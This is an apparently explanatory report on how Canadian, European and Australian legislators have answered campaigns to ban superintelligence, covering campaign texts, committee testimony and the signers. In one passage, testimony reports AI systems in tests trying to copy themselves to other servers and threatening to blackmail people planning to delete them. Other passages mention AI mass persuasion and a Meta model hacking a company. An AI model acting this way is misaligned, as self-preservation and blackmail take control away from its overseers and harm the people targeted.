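# How legislators in continental Europe, Canada and Australia have answered calls to prohibit superintelligence

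## What legislators were asked to support

Superintelligence is AI that would surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It remains hypothetical, but several leading AI companies have said they intend to build it. Since 2023, campaign groups have asked elected legislators to acknowledge that AI could cause human extinction, and since 2025 they have also asked them to support a legal ban on developing superintelligence. The groups took these requests to the European Parliament and to national parliaments in Europe, Canada and Australia, among other places. Their requests differed, so a legislator who declined to sign one text might have signed another.

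### Why some researchers fear loss of control

The fear starts from how developers make these systems, as Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety firm Conjecture, explained to a Canadian parliamentary committee on 1 December 2025 (House of Commons ETHI Committee, *Evidence*, 2025). Developers train a neural network on vast amounts of data rather than writing a modern AI model line by line, and they can neither fully explain nor reliably correct the resulting behaviour. Leahy quoted the head of one large AI company as saying that developers understand perhaps 3 per cent of how their models work, and thought even that figure too high. If companies used the same method to build something better than people at science, politics and war, they might lose the ability to direct it, correct it or shut it down. Companies are also trying to automate AI research itself, so that each system could help to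 build a better one, and by the time anyone wanted to intervene it might be too late. The last step of the argument, from loss of control to extinction, is the least developed. Leahy told the committee only that a good future was hard to imagine if such systems existed and nobody controlled them.

Experts disagree about how serious the risks are. *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (Deutschlandfunk, 2026) reported in September 2026 that more and more AI developers were warning of extinction, while other experts thought the warnings exaggerated. That month, the heads of some of the biggest AI companies called for action, which President Trump vehemently opposed (Karadeglija, 2026, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*). *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), a set of comments for German journalists, described the risks as real but hard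 to measure. The International AI Safety Report 2026, cited in *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht* (Fersen, 2026), found that existing systems could not yet cause a full loss of control but were gaining some of the abilities needed to do so.

So the dispute is about future systems, and present ones do little to settle it, but campaigners still cite present incidents. WeMove Europe's August petition, *KI sollte uns dienen, nicht den Tech-Milliardären!* (2026), opens with a case in which an AI model from Meta hacked a real company. The case is evidence of poor containment, which is a much less serious problem than a system that nobody can shut down.

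### From a warning to a ban

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the earliest of the texts, a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. To make the subject easier to raise, the centre added a preamble about how difficult people found it to voice concern over the most severe risks, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Signers acknowledged the danger and how it ranked against others, but the statement proposed no policy, and the company heads who signed it went on building the technology.

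Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly in New York in September 2025. Red lines are agreed limits on AI uses or behaviours that would apply everywhere. Signers urge governments to reach an international agreement on such limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers themselves planned for less by that date, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers to launch them. Armangau's *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* names two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) among the first signers.

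The organisers leave scientists and diplomats to decide which lines to draw, but give examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Two of the examples come close to covering superintelligence. One would forbid systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and the other would forbid systems that people could not switch off at once after losing control of them. Under both, a company could still build something far beyond human ability, provided that people authorised each step and kept a working off switch. The call does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". The organisers left out "extinction" because they expected that most heads of state would otherwise refuse to sign, and wrote about human control instead.

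The Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, asked for a ban a month later, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Governments could keep the ban after both conditions were met, and no company could satisfy either condition by its own assurances. The institute did not specify who would measure the scientific consensus, how strong the public support would have to be, or which body would impose the ban. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi cited the institute's own polling, with 64 per cent in agreement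 and 5 per cent for the status quo.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presents the 2025 statement as building on the centre's one-sentence statement from 2023. That is a fair account of the history, but agreeing with the 2023 statement does not commit someone to the 2025 one, since a person can rank extinction from AI among the world's gravest risks and still think a ban is the wrong response.

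ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators directly, wrote different texts for different countries. Signers of its 2026 *Campaign Statement* for Canada agree that protecting Canadians from superintelligence "must be a national security priority" and that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. "Trust but verify" comes from the arms-control talks of the 1980s and means that each side makes a promise and the others may check that it is kept. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), lists tools that a coalition of countries could use, including inspections, sanctions and shared monitoring, all of which governments have used against the spread of nuclear weapons.

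It is harder to specify what inspectors would examine. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of ControlAI who appeared beside Leahy at the House of Commons ETHI Committee, spoke of "precursors" to superintelligence, such as data centres, hacking ability and AI that can advance AI research without human oversight. Because data centres have economic value and hacking has military value, Alfour wanted countries to agree to regulate and monitor both, and to halt only the programmes that aim at superintelligence. He conceded that the list of precursors would keep changing.

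The German text is identical or nearly identical, except that "Germans" replaces "Canadians". One version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany stated that "Canada should negotiate" the regime and invited members of the House of Lords to sign. These look like leftovers from templates, which ControlAI may since have corrected, and the intended request is still clear.

British legislators got a milder text that includes no prohibition. Signers of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the UK agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A total of ControlAI's supporters across countries therefore combines people who asked for a ban with people who asked for regulation.

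| Text | What a signer agrees to | Who would have to act | When the limit could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI is a global priority | Nobody in particular | No limit in the text |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | An international agreement should forbid some AI uses and behaviours | Governments jointly, by the end of 2026 | Open |
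| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Unspecified | Not before scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| ControlAI, UK text | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | The UK government | No ban in the text |
| ControlAI, Canadian and German texts, 2026 | An international regime that prohibits superintelligence | The national government, by negotiating | No condition for lifting it |

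The boundary between regulation and a ban is not always clear. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, endorsed the Canadian campaign, arguing that developers could not currently comply with any effective regulation because they do not understand what they are building. If he is right, a strict safety requirement would stop the work, as a ban would. The WeMove Europe petition relies on such a requirement, under which companies would suspend the development of dangerous systems until they had proved to independent assessors that the systems were safe. A legislator who expects developers to pass this test can consistently support the requirement and oppose a ban.

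### A definition that contains the danger

The Canadian text begins by defining superintelligent AI as systems able, on their own, to "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Andrea Miotti says that by March 2026 a member of ControlAI's coalition had already put the same words into an amendment to a cybersecurity bill in the UK Parliament.

The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence by ability, as a system that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This leaves open whether such a system would be dangerous, and a signer can doubt that it would. Under the Canadian definition the question does not arise, because a system that stayed under human oversight would not count as superintelligent, however able it was.

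This definition makes the text easier for legislators to sign. Few politicians want to defend machines that escape oversight and compromise national security, and a legislator can agree to prohibit such machines while doubting that AI with greater-than-human ability would behave that way. It probably also explains why ControlAI did not need to include conditions for lifting the ban, because a system that developers could show they controlled would fall outside the definition anyway.

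With this definition, however, a signer knows less about what the ban would cover. A company could argue that its system is controllable and therefore exempt, and an inspector would have to judge whether a system could escape before anyone had built it. The definition might also cover a program that is skilled at hacking but not at anything else.

The rest of the Canadian text also depends on the definition. ControlAI contrasts benign AI with superintelligent AI, and supports the contrast with expert warnings of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement was weaker. Its signers made reducing the risk a priority alongside nuclear war, but they did not compare the size of the two dangers or mention superintelligence. The Center's own headline did compare them, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Leahy made the link to superintelligence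 in testimony, telling the Canadian committee that the risk comes from superintelligence.

ControlAI has not kept to one definition of superintelligence. Its page for the general public, *Superintelligent AI*, defines the term as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Leahy, who advises the group, defined it as AI that is more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks and able to act beyond human control. A legislator who speaks against superintelligence after a briefing could have either definition in mind.

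### The groups and their methods

ControlAI is a company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax category for non-profits that may lobby freely. According to its *About Us* page, it drafts bills, makes videos and seeks press coverage. In October 2026 the German technology outlet heise online devoted an episode of its AI series, *KI-Update Deep-Dive*, to the group's demand for a ban.

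ControlAI's main method is the private briefing. Its staff write to legislators without any introduction, meet those who reply, describe the extinction risk and ask for public support. They began in Britain, expanded to the United States, Canada and Germany, and had reached 279 lawmakers by March 2026. Andrea Miotti wrote that the group often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risk and leaves with their support. ControlAI takes this as proof that briefings work, but some legislators may have endorsed the text on the basis of a single conversation with the people who wrote it.

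Samuel Buteau, a former safety researcher at the Quebec AI institute Mila, leads ControlAI's work in Canada. ControlAI has also testified before committees of both houses of Parliament there and submitted written evidence.

Constituents also put pressure on legislators. ControlAI runs a web tool that lets people message an MP in a minute or two. *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, a website for people in Germany and the EU, directs visitors to that tool and to Abgeordnetenwatch, a platform where anyone can question an MEP or a member of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. The questions and replies are public. A question there can draw a written position from a legislator who might ignore a pre-written email and would never sign a campaign text.

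PauseAI is an international movement of citizens' groups that want to halt development of the most powerful AI until people can make it safe. Its German group uses petitions, rallies and direct contact. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) describes a demonstration of about 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November 2026, the day before a government summit on digital policy. The group had also won the support of 153 professors for an appeal for an AI safety treaty, and had been in touch with more than 100 Bundestag offices since January.

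Lobbyists in Germany must register what they are lobbying for. PauseAI Germany's entry, *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), is more detailed than any of the texts that legislators were asked to sign. It contains the Future of Life Institute's two conditions for lifting a ban and adds some practical arrangements that the institute had left out. An international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would approve the training of systems above a technical threshold, independent testers would examine systems before release, and countries would verify one another's compliance. ControlAI's entry of 19 January, *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026), mentions only safety standards and oversight, but ControlAI replaced it within hours.

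### Endorsement, motion, resolution and law

An endorsement is a named legislator's public support for a campaign's text. On its Canadian page, ControlAI invites MPs and senators to send an email if they would like their name and face to appear there. An endorsement has no legal effect and does not bind the legislator's chamber, and the legislator can withdraw it.

A motion is a proposal that members put to a chamber for a decision. Until the vote, it expresses only its sponsors' wishes. Many motions ask the government to act. In Germany, these follow a set formula in which the Bundestag "calls on" the federal government to do a list of things. If a majority adopts such a motion, it becomes a resolution, the stated opinion of the whole chamber. Ministers may find a resolution awkward to ignore, but as a rule they are legally free to do so. Members of the European Parliament cannot introduce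 EU laws, but they can pass a resolution asking the European Commission to propose one. The Commission can decline if it gives its reasons.

A law binds everyone it covers, and courts and regulators can enforce it. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, took effect as binding law in all member states after the European Parliament and the national governments agreed on it. A bill is only a proposed law, and one from an individual member seldom passes if the government opposes it. In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On 1 November, PauseAI Deutschland noted that the Bundestag had no comparable bill before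 it.

The international regime proposed in ControlAI's Canadian and German texts would require a treaty. Legislators do not negotiate treaties, so those who endorse the texts are asking ministers to act. In Canada and Australia, the government can negotiate and ratify a treaty without a vote in parliament, although it needs legislation to change domestic law. In Germany, the Bundestag must approve treaties that touch on federal legislation. The European Commission usually negotiates for the EU on a mandate from the member states, and most agreements then need the European Parliament's consent.

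## Canadian MPs and senators who back an international prohibition

In early June 2026, more than 30 Canadian MPs and senators publicly backed an international ban on developing superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. They included Liberals, Conservatives, the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, and senators who belong to no party. ControlAI launched the campaign a few days before the federal government released its national AI strategy. Officials must have nearly finished the strategy by then, so the endorsements probably did little to shape it.

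### Nine months of briefings

ControlAI had been meeting legislators since 2025. It says that its staff briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and that Samuel Buteau alone briefed 34 in February 2026. Because the meetings were private, outsiders cannot check what the legislators heard or what doubts they raised.

ControlAI's witnesses appeared at public hearings of the House of Commons committees on ethics and on industry, and of the Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications. The ethics committee, which also covers privacy and access to information, agreed in September 2025 to study AI and its regulation, and then heard from several people about superintelligence. On 26 November, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, warned members about AI smarter than the smartest humans at every mental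 task, according to the committee's transcript. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour appeared on 1 December. On 26 January 2026, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, a Canadian campaigner for AI safety, told the committee that Canada should push for global safety measures and hold nationwide public hearings on AI.

These witnesses shared a fear but disagreed about how to respond to it. MIRI's head thought a global shutdown was not yet politically feasible. He wanted countries to build an "off-switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to jointly halt the most advanced AI later. When the Bloc MP Luc Thériault put this idea to Leahy and Alfour, they saw value in it but thought it came too late in the process. They wanted to stop the development itself, because people might not recognise the first superintelligent system until well after it was built.

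### The case for a ban

Leahy told the House of Commons ETHI Committee that the government should publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction, begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit it, and prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil. The agreement would also restrict the use of AI to build better AI.

Alfour told the committee that no country should act against its own interests or on blind trust. He argued that a domestic ban on superintelligence met both conditions, because a superintelligent system would threaten the security of whichever country built it. Limits on data centres and hacking tools, he said, needed an international agreement, because a country that accepted them alone would be at a disadvantage while others went ahead.

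This is the strongest part of the case because it does not rely on goodwill. Each side in an ordinary arms race gains something by getting ahead, but Leahy denied that anyone could gain here: "There is no winning, ultimately, if superintelligence is built." A government that believed him would halt its own programmes even if its rivals carried on, and would have strong reason to persuade them to stop too.

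The argument depends on the premise that nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that thought it had even a fair chance of controlling one might still race to build it, particularly if it expected a rival to do the same. Leahy replies that developers have no sound basis for such confidence. In April he told senators that the companies were "delusionally optimistic" about keeping control.

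The two witnesses also explained why they would regulate the development of superintelligence and not just its use. A finished system would probably be a computer file that people could copy and might never manage to delete. Developers already discover abilities in their models that they did not know about when they built them. Regulators can often shut down a chemical plant or withdraw a drug after something goes wrong. The witnesses thought a similar response would remain possible for present-day AI, for which they recommended strict rules on dangerous applications and legal liability for developers. They did not want to halt AI in general, and said they enjoyed many applications already on the market.

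Leahy cited 1987 as a precedent. That year, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear disarmament treaty and joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He argued that rivals can agree on a prohibition when they see a common danger. The example supports that claim, but by 1987 scientists had already measured the hole in the ozone layer, and manufacturers were working on substitutes for the chemicals. Governments considering a ban on superintelligence have no comparable measurement, and the companies involved expect enormous profits from the technology they would have to give up.

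Leahy, by then ControlAI's director for the United States, returned to Parliament on 15 April 2026 to address the Senate transport and communications committee. He repeated his first two requests but softened the third, asking the government to monitor the threat closely and draw up detailed plans for different scenarios instead of preventing development on Canadian soil. He had not abandoned the idea of a domestic ban, since he told Senator Réjean Aucoin later that evening, "It should be illegal to attempt to build superintelligence." But in the statement they signed in June, legislators asked Canada to negotiate and did not explicitly request a Canadian law.

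In the Senate, Leahy also described what might eventually satisfy him. Before anyone builds a nuclear reactor, its designers must write a detailed case for why it is safe, and a regulator must check that case and issue a licence. Leahy said that nobody knows how to write such a case for a superintelligent system, but that generations of the best scientists might make a lot of progress, and regulation would give them a reason to try. He was describing a long halt that might end. That is closer to the Future of Life Institute's position than to the text of ControlAI's statement, which mentions no end.

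Leahy overstated some of his claims to the two committees. In December he said that no legally binding AI safety regulations existed. That was true of Canada, but the EU AI Act already imposed binding duties on the providers of the most capable models. In April he told senators that it was rare to find an expert who thought superintelligence was more than ten years away. Carole Piovesan, a technology lawyer who also testified to the ethics committee, described more disagreement among experts. She contrasted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who fear machines that exceed human intelligence, with Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, who expects the technology to extend human abilities. Piovesan thought superintelligence was "decades away or less".

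### What members and senators asked back

The most common doubt was about other countries. Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative on the ethics committee, asked whether Canada would fall behind if it slowed down. The chair gave Alfour 20 seconds to answer, and he said that stopping would not hurt Canada because no country could control the result.

Michael Barrett, another Conservative, asked whether Canada would be left watching its adversaries, without tools to defend itself, if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty. The witness replied that once superintelligence exists, everyone loses, including the country that built it. Until then, the witness said, countries can still steer their systems and gain a great deal from stronger ones, so there is a real race. The witness admitted that without international agreements "things will go badly". In saying so, the witness conceded much of Barrett's concern,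 because that race is what would lead countries to superintelligence. Barrett also asked whether Canada could use its own AI models to defend against those of hostile states, and he did not get a direct answer.

Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, said he agreed about the risk but wanted to know exactly what the witnesses would halt. Canadians mostly use AI systems from foreign companies, he said, so halting development in Canada would leave those systems in place. He also doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons, because software crosses borders more easily. The witnesses partly conceded the point. They said that uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to hide, and that data centres share some of those features but models that anyone can download do not. Sari hoped for an international agreement but was not optimistic about reaching one.

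Two other members of the ethics committee, the Liberals Linda Lapointe and Leslie Church, asked instead about the existing Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up in 2024 to test advanced systems. Alfour replied that the institute could observe but had no power to regulate or constrain anyone, and that somebody should have that power. Lapointe found the evidence "very disturbing" but was still confident that countries could succeed if they all negotiated.

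Senators found the threat harder to picture. Donna Dasko asked what an AI system would want, given that it has no human desire for wealth or prestige. Leahy said nobody knew. He added that in tests, some systems had already tried to copy themselves to other servers or threatened to blackmail people who planned to delete them, although nobody had programmed them to. He expected the danger to come from millions or billions of competing systems, not a single machine with a plan. Dasko asked how these systems could take control of a democracy. Leahy answered that they could persuade people on a mass scale, as if every citizen had a personal intelligence agent assigned to deceive, bribe and threaten them. The trade press emphasized this part of his evidence, and The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) put the danger to democracy ahead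 of extinction.

Duncan Wilson suspected that it was already too late to contain the technology. If Canada's allies banned superintelligence, he said, it would be "like squeezing Jell-O", and the companies would move to a less careful country. He asked what Canada could do to protect itself. Leahy said that countries in a "trust but verify" regime should keep the right to defend themselves against anyone who broke the rules, as they would against weapons of mass destruction. He mentioned law enforcement, the military and sanctions. Legislators who sign the June statement have not agreed to all of this, but Leahy's remarks suggest how far enforcement might have to go if a government or company ignored a prohibition.

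Dawn Arnold, who called the evidence "somewhat panic-inducing", asked whether there was support for this anywhere in the world. Leahy pointed to more than 100 British parliamentarians, but he said they were calling for binding regulation, which is less than the ban he was asking Canada to negotiate. Arnold also observed that the companies were selling AI to governments as the answer to most of their other problems. Leahy did not ask Canada to disengage from the technology, and he opposed slowing data centre construction in the West because he thought the companies would move to China or elsewhere and carry on.

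Paula Simons was the bluntest of the senators. She began by saying she would put her questions to the other witness, "since I don't believe in the Butlerian Jihad," the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. She asked about children who use chatbots to write their essays, and about artists whose work AI companies take without paying. She did not argue that superintelligence was impossible or harmless, but she thought other things deserved the committee's time. Several of her colleagues also spent some of their time on children and chatbots.

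The other witness was Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary. She wanted a general law requiring companies to assess and reduce the risks of their products. She thought it should also include "no-go zones", because managing a risk means accepting that some things will go wrong. Those zones could cover superintelligence, though she did not propose banning it. She saw little sign of worldwide cooperation, and thought Canada would do better to coordinate its laws with those of like-minded countries.

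### Who signed

ControlAI published its list of Canadian supporters at the launch, and AI Governance Tracker had added three senators by 19 June. Most Canadian senators sit in groups that do not impose a party line, so the table gives each senator's group where ControlAI supplied it.

| Party or Senate group | Supporters named in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Liberal | Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, MPs |
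| Conservative | William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall and Arnold Viersen, MPs; Mary Jane McCallum, senator |
| Bloc Québécois | Martin Champoux, MP, on behalf of the party's MPs |
| Independent MP | Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay |
| Independent Senators Group | Tony Loffreda and Kim Pate |
| Canadian Senators Group | Colin Deacon |
| Senators added by 19 June | Paulette Senior, Judy White and Jim Quinn |

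The table has 16 names, but only 12 supporters from outside the Bloc were on the list at the launch. The total exceeds 30 only if it includes the Bloc MPs for whom Champoux signed, who must make up at least 60 per cent of it. His signature on their behalf could mean more than individual signatures would, since a party that commits all its MPs has made the ban close to party policy, but we learn less about each MP from it. Some may have studied the question closely, as Thériault evidently had, and others may simply have gone along with their colleagues. For the same reason, dividing the number of supporters by the 120 or so legislators that ControlAI briefed would not give a meaningful success rate.

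The three Liberals have all served as cabinet ministers, but none was in the cabinet at the launch. A minister who endorsed the statement would have committed the government to a negotiation it had not announced. Wilkinson, one of the campaign's best-known supporters, was leaving Parliament just as the campaign became public. The House bid him farewell on 2 June before he took up a diplomatic post, according to openparliament.ca, a website that republishes and summarises the debates.

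No New Democrat or Green MP is among those named. Quebec is strongly represented, with Guilbeault, Godin, Savard-Tremblay and Loffreda on the list besides the Bloc. Buteau used to work at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and the Quebec press has covered Bengio's warnings for years. Either could have added to Quebec's support, although the Bloc's decision to sign as a group may be enough to explain most of it.

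None of the senators who questioned Leahy in April is among the named supporters. Of the MPs who questioned him in December, only Thériault is, through his party. The signatures seem to have come from the private briefings rather than the public hearings, though the hearings may have spread the argument.

### The supporters' own reasons

ControlAI lists its supporters' names, photos and parties but not their reasons, so it is hard to tell what persuaded Guilbeault or Stevenson, for example. Supporters from such different parties may have had different motives. Two Bloc MPs explained some of their thinking in committee before their party signed.

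Thériault returned to the subject at several meetings. After MIRI's head gave evidence in November, he said he had been struck by "the way we can lose control", according to openparliament.ca. Five days later he argued that Parliament had less time than people supposed, because computing power was growing exponentially and AI models seemed to be improving at a similar rate. He thought these trends contradicted the claim that talk of losing control is alarmist and that legislators can deal with superintelligence when it arrives. Summing up what he had heard from Leahy and Alfour, he called AI "a monster in the making" and said its development could not continue without better regulation.

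His other questions show a broader distrust of the industry. He criticised the government for putting the economic benefits of AI ahead of rules, and asked about discrimination by AI systems. He also cited two coal-fired power stations in Mumbai that would stay open past their planned closure to supply Amazon's data centres. Thériault seems to see superintelligence as the worst outcome of an industry that was already escaping democratic control. A legislator could hold that view without accepting every step of ControlAI's argument about extinction.

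Maxime Blanchette-Joncas, also of the Bloc, was more concerned with a gap in the law. In an exchange with a witness, recorded by openparliament.ca, he noted that no mechanism existed to regulate superintelligence, which he distinguished from specialised AI. ControlAI's statement draws the same distinction, contrasting superintelligent AI with the many benign AI systems. This distinction lets a legislator support a ban and still want Canadian hospitals and factories to use AI, which is helpful because the Canadian government is keen for them to do so.

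Senator Senior may have come to support the statement through her committee work. She chairs the Senate human rights committee, which began studying how AI affects human rights and economic security in February 2026. ControlAI gave evidence to that committee, and she was among the statement's supporters by June.

### What Parliament has done since the hearings

The ethics committee has been slow to finish its study. In April 2026 its chair, Conservative John Brassard, blamed competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship for keeping members from their work on AI (The Wire Report, *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee*, 2026). The committee does not appear to have published any recommendations on superintelligence since then.

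Other committees have studied different parts of the subject. In April, one House committee released a report with 13 recommendations, including visible labels for content made with AI, according to CFJC Today. The industry committee, where ControlAI also testified, held its last meeting on AI on 16 June and planned to report in the autumn. Its topics included defence, autonomous weapons and public trust, according to Giuliani (2026), writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada. The Senate of Canada has ordered its social affairs committee to submit the final report of its own AI study by 31 December 2026.

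None of the four committees that heard from ControlAI appears to have recommended a prohibition. A committee recommendation would carry more weight than the endorsements, because members would have to agree on a text after hearing from opponents as well, and the government would normally have to reply if the committee asked it to.

In the Senate, Rosemary Moodie opened an inquiry into the safe and productive development of AI. In an inquiry, senators debate a subject without voting on it. In his speech on 9 June, P.J. Prosper discussed AI in everyday life, its reported use to fire missiles in Iran, and an effort by technology executives to prevent AI-designed biological weapons (Senate of Canada, *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Supporters of a ban could use such a debate to explain their position, but they do not appear to have introduced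 a bill or a motion, which Alex Sobel has tried to do in Britain.

### A country without an AI statute

Canada has no general law on AI. In 2022 the government proposed one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session before MPs had passed it. Mark Carney's government, elected that spring, has not revived it.

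Piovesan, who had favoured the bill, explained to the ethics committee how it would have worked. A company would have had to consider the context in which people would use its system, assess the system's potential impact, and take proportionate precautions. The bill would also have created a commissioner for AI and data, but it would not have prohibited superintelligence. Its approach was designed for systems with a known purpose, such as sorting job applications, where a company can estimate who might be harmed if something goes wrong. Still, the bill would have given regulators some legal authority over developers, which a later Parliament could have extended.

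Without the act, Canada relies on general laws and on promises from companies. Laidlaw told senators that the country had a privacy law, which she considered outdated, but no law that specifically regulated AI. Samir Chhabra, an official from the industry department, told the Senate human rights committee in February 2026 that human rights law applies to decisions whatever technology people use to make them, and that federal departments must follow a directive on automated decisions. The government has also had a voluntary code of conduct since 2023 for the most advanced systems that generate text and images. Forty-six companies had signed the code, but it is not legally binding.

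The supporters of the June statement are therefore asking Canada to negotiate a worldwide ban on a technology that it does not regulate at home. A country can negotiate before it legislates, but Canada would start from an awkward position, because its negotiators would be asking other countries to accept inspections that no Canadian regulator yet has the power to carry out.

### The government's answer

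Soon after taking office in 2025, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He appeared before the House of Commons ethics committee (ETHI) on 5 February 2026, after 10 requests, by Thériault's count. He told the committee that the coming strategy would follow the principle of "AI for all" and have three aims: to build, to empower and to protect. Under the third aim, he mentioned the AI Safety Institute, privacy and the protection of children. He did not mention superintelligence in his opening statement, though he said that AI safety was a global challenge and needed global cooperation.

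The government released the strategy in June and committed to new privacy and online safety laws. MLT Aikins' *Canada's new AI strategy and OPC Annual Report* (2026) advises companies to expect rules on matters such as deepfakes, children's privacy and surveillance pricing (using personal data to set prices). These matters all concern existing AI.

By September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives, and the heads of several AI companies had said that development should slow down. At a conference in Montreal on 16 September, someone asked Solomon whether he believed that AI posed an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he replied, without saying whether he believed it did. According to Karadeglija, he called the growing appetite for regulation a good thing, but added that the warnings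 were not new and that Canada had already taken a lot of action.

He cited the AI Safety Institute as evidence. Karadeglija reports that the institute received $50 million in the national strategy, but the money may not be new, because Chhabra had given the same figure in February for a five-year commitment the government made in 2024. At $10 million a year, the institute's budget is small next to the $2 billion the government has set aside for computing power.

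Solomon's larger announcement that day was that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop AI with safety ahead of commercial aims. LawZero is working on Scientist AI, a new kind of system that it intends to make trustworthy from the start. Supporters of a ban can welcome this, since a prohibition would give such research more time. But funding the search for a safe way to build very capable AI is different from a ban, because companies elsewhere remain free to build it by the methods that alarm Bengio.

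Solomon also shared the stage with a sceptic, Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, the best-known Canadian developer of AI models. Gomez objected to people who put the chance of human extinction at, for example, 10 per cent. He said such a number was not a mathematical result and misled the public. He has a fair point about the numbers, but the statement that the MPs and senators signed does not contain one, and a danger can be serious even if nobody can calculate its probability. Gomez also suspected that a few large American companies wanted to shape the rules and shut out their competitors. Cohere is one of those competitors, so it has an interest in the outcome too. At the February hearing, a Conservative MP had put federal support for the company at $240 million.

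Carney came closer than his minister to what the campaign wants. In an interview that week he proposed an international "technology stability board", along the lines of the Financial Stability Board. The G20 governments set up that board in 2009, after the banking crisis, to bring finance ministries, central banks and regulators together. Its members watch for dangers and agree on common standards, but they are not legally bound to apply them. Asked whether Canada would lead the effort, Solomon said only that Carney had talked to other leaders about it and that no single country was trying to take the credit. A board on this model could warn governments about superintelligence and might help them agree on how to test for it, but it would have no power to forbid a company to build it or to send in inspectors.

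## Australian signatories and the government's refusal

PauseAI Australia, the small, volunteer-run national branch of the PauseAI movement, asked politicians to sign the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence. At least one federal senator agreed, and in December 2025 the group reported that five politicians had signed. It has far fewer resources than ControlAI and had about 70 newsletter subscribers in January 2026.

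### A question at a town hall

In November 2025, PauseAI Australia publicly asked David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), to sign the statement, and he said he would. In its entry for December, the group says that emails from volunteers and a question at a live town hall prompted five politicians to sign. It repeats the figure on its campaigns page but doesn't name the politicians in either place.

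Pocock is probably one of the five, because the group mentions only one town-hall question about the statement and his November exchange fits the description. The group had reported five Australian signers by the end of 2025 if he is one of them, or six if he is not.

Without knowing who the other politicians are, we can't tell whether they sit in the federal parliament or in a state or territory assembly, whose members have no vote on federal law. Much of the group's work took place in Canberra, which has both the federal parliament and the ACT's own assembly. Two members of that assembly, Laura Nuttall and Peter Cain, read excerpts aloud at an October 2025 event for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the extinction risk from superintelligence. Another, Mark Parton, had asked at a budget hearing about OpenAI's admission that its ChatGPT Agent could help novices develop biological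 weapons. Their interest does not mean that they signed.

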